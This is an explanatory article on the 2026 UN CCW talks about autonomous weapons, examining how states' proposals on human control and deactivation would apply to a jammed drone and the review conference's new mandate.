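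According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate said that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. China proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, but it did not ask for automatic deactivation to be compulsory or specify who decides when such capabilities are needed. In 2018, it had treated the lack of any means of termination as a characteristic of the worst weapons.

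Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Israel called them practical tools for specific circumstances and wanted the words "where appropriate" added. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary as a minimum. It pointed out that the text set no maximum area or search time, and that some of the measures required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user actually do it. It accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, so long as people control its effects.

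Ukraine has as much reason as any country to want drones that keep working when jammed, but it spoke in favour of keeping the measures and cited parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. The closest parallel to a jammed drone is a naval mine that its user no longer controls, which the 1907 rules cover.

### What the adopted text kept

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the old paragraph 34. Under its December version, states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that he deleted the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might dilute existing obligations.

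The experts adopted their report by consensus in the night of 4 to 5 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch complains that the final version:

- removes references to design and development;
- narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL;
- cuts the reference to ethical considerations;
- drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

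It blames Russia and the United States, among others. (The chair's later summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider than IHL.)

Deactivation is not on this list of losses, so some form of it probably survived. The lettering of the text also suggests this. In early September the limit on changing mission parameters was the third measure and deactivation the fourth. The chair then split one of the first two measures in two, and by 4 September Türkiye was referring to that limit as 36(d), which would make deactivation 36(e). Neither Human Rights Watch nor the chair's summary gives the clause's adopted wording. If it still contains "and/or", it still allows a choice between a stop command and a timer.

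The loss of "design and development" from the text matters for jammed drones because a commander can't add an abort receiver or a disarming circuit to a finished drone just before an attack. If the text covers only use, it can bar commanders from launching an unsuitable weapon without requiring manufacturers to build a better one.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that, in its interpretation, the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase. It also said that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

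Türkiye has a good case that constant control is not required, since Norway and the ICRC also accept this. But its reading does not settle whether a person must be able to intervene when the facts change during a long search. A jammed drone that stayed within its authorised area and time would probably comply with the text as Türkiye reads it, even if its operator was trying to recall it.

The text does not cover most drones with terminal guidance. Its characterisation excludes weapons that can attack only a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. So if a pilot locks a simple drone on to a tank and then loses the link, only existing law applies, but the text does cover the drone if its software can also choose targets.

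### Whether new rules should be binding

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons weaken the connection between a person's decision and its result. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of such a weapon probably won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for limits before the weapons spread beyond control.

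In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase. The ICRC fears that such weapons, once they exist, will also reach police forces and armed groups. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

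At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations would undermine international law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

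Russia took the opposing view at the same preparatory meeting, saying that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also said that such weapons can significantly reduce the harmful effects of fighting. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

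Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty and sought more flexibility in the September text on human judgment. In 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots"), the American delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and would promote standards of responsible behaviour.

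The claim that existing law suffices is weak for jammed drones, because lawyers already disagree about whether the duty to cancel an attack ends at launch when nobody can stop the weapon. A new rule could settle that. A non-binding text could also settle it, as the Americans suggested, but only if its wording were specific. Flexible wording on human judgment would not resolve the disagreement. The claim that these weapons reduce harm needs evidence that the software chooses targets well, and nobody has published independent combat data on that.

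### One jammed drone under each proposal

Suppose an army sends a drone to spend 20 minutes searching a road for tanks. A jammer cuts its link after two minutes, and the operator then learns that refugees have camped beside the road.

| Proposal | What it would require of this drone |
|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Nothing, because the drone has a receiver and does not learn in flight |
| Draft of December 2025 | A stop command or a self-deactivation mechanism, so the 20-minute timer is enough |
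| Ireland, September 2026 | Some way for people's decision to stop it to take effect during the other 18 minutes |
| Norway, September 2026 | The same, at least from the moment the refugees require a new judgment |
| China, September 2026 | Deactivation and self-destruction capabilities, if someone considers them needed |
| ICRC, 2026 | Attacks on military objects only, preset limits and a means of deactivation |
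| Russia and the United States | Compliance with existing law, under each state's own form of control |

Only the Irish and Norwegian proposals clearly address what happens after the operator learns that refugees are near the target. The ICRC's restriction to military objects would stop the drone from attacking a bus, but not a tank with refugees sleeping next to it. Protecting them would still depend on deactivating the drone, or on the army having chosen a road where nobody was likely to camp.

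### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Before it began, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, just over half its membership. Бондаренко says that more than 100 states supported a new treaty at the conference, that Russia drew out the talks, and that the United States did not back binding rules either.

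The conference gave the experts two more years. They are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

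The new mandate still goes further than the last one, under which the experts were to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements" (United Nations, 2025). They must now produce an instrument, though it may be a non-binding declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

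Since decisions under the CCW need consensus, Russia or the United States can still prevent a protocol in 2028. Supporters could take the matter to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. Russia considers any forum other than the CCW counterproductive.

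Campaigners argued in 2021 that willing states should agree among themselves and put pressure on the rest, as happened with anti-personnel mines. That precedent has become less encouraging. Russia never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness. If Ukraine, which supported or was open to a protocol, joined a treaty without Russia, only Ukraine would have to keep the ability to stop its drones in the present war.
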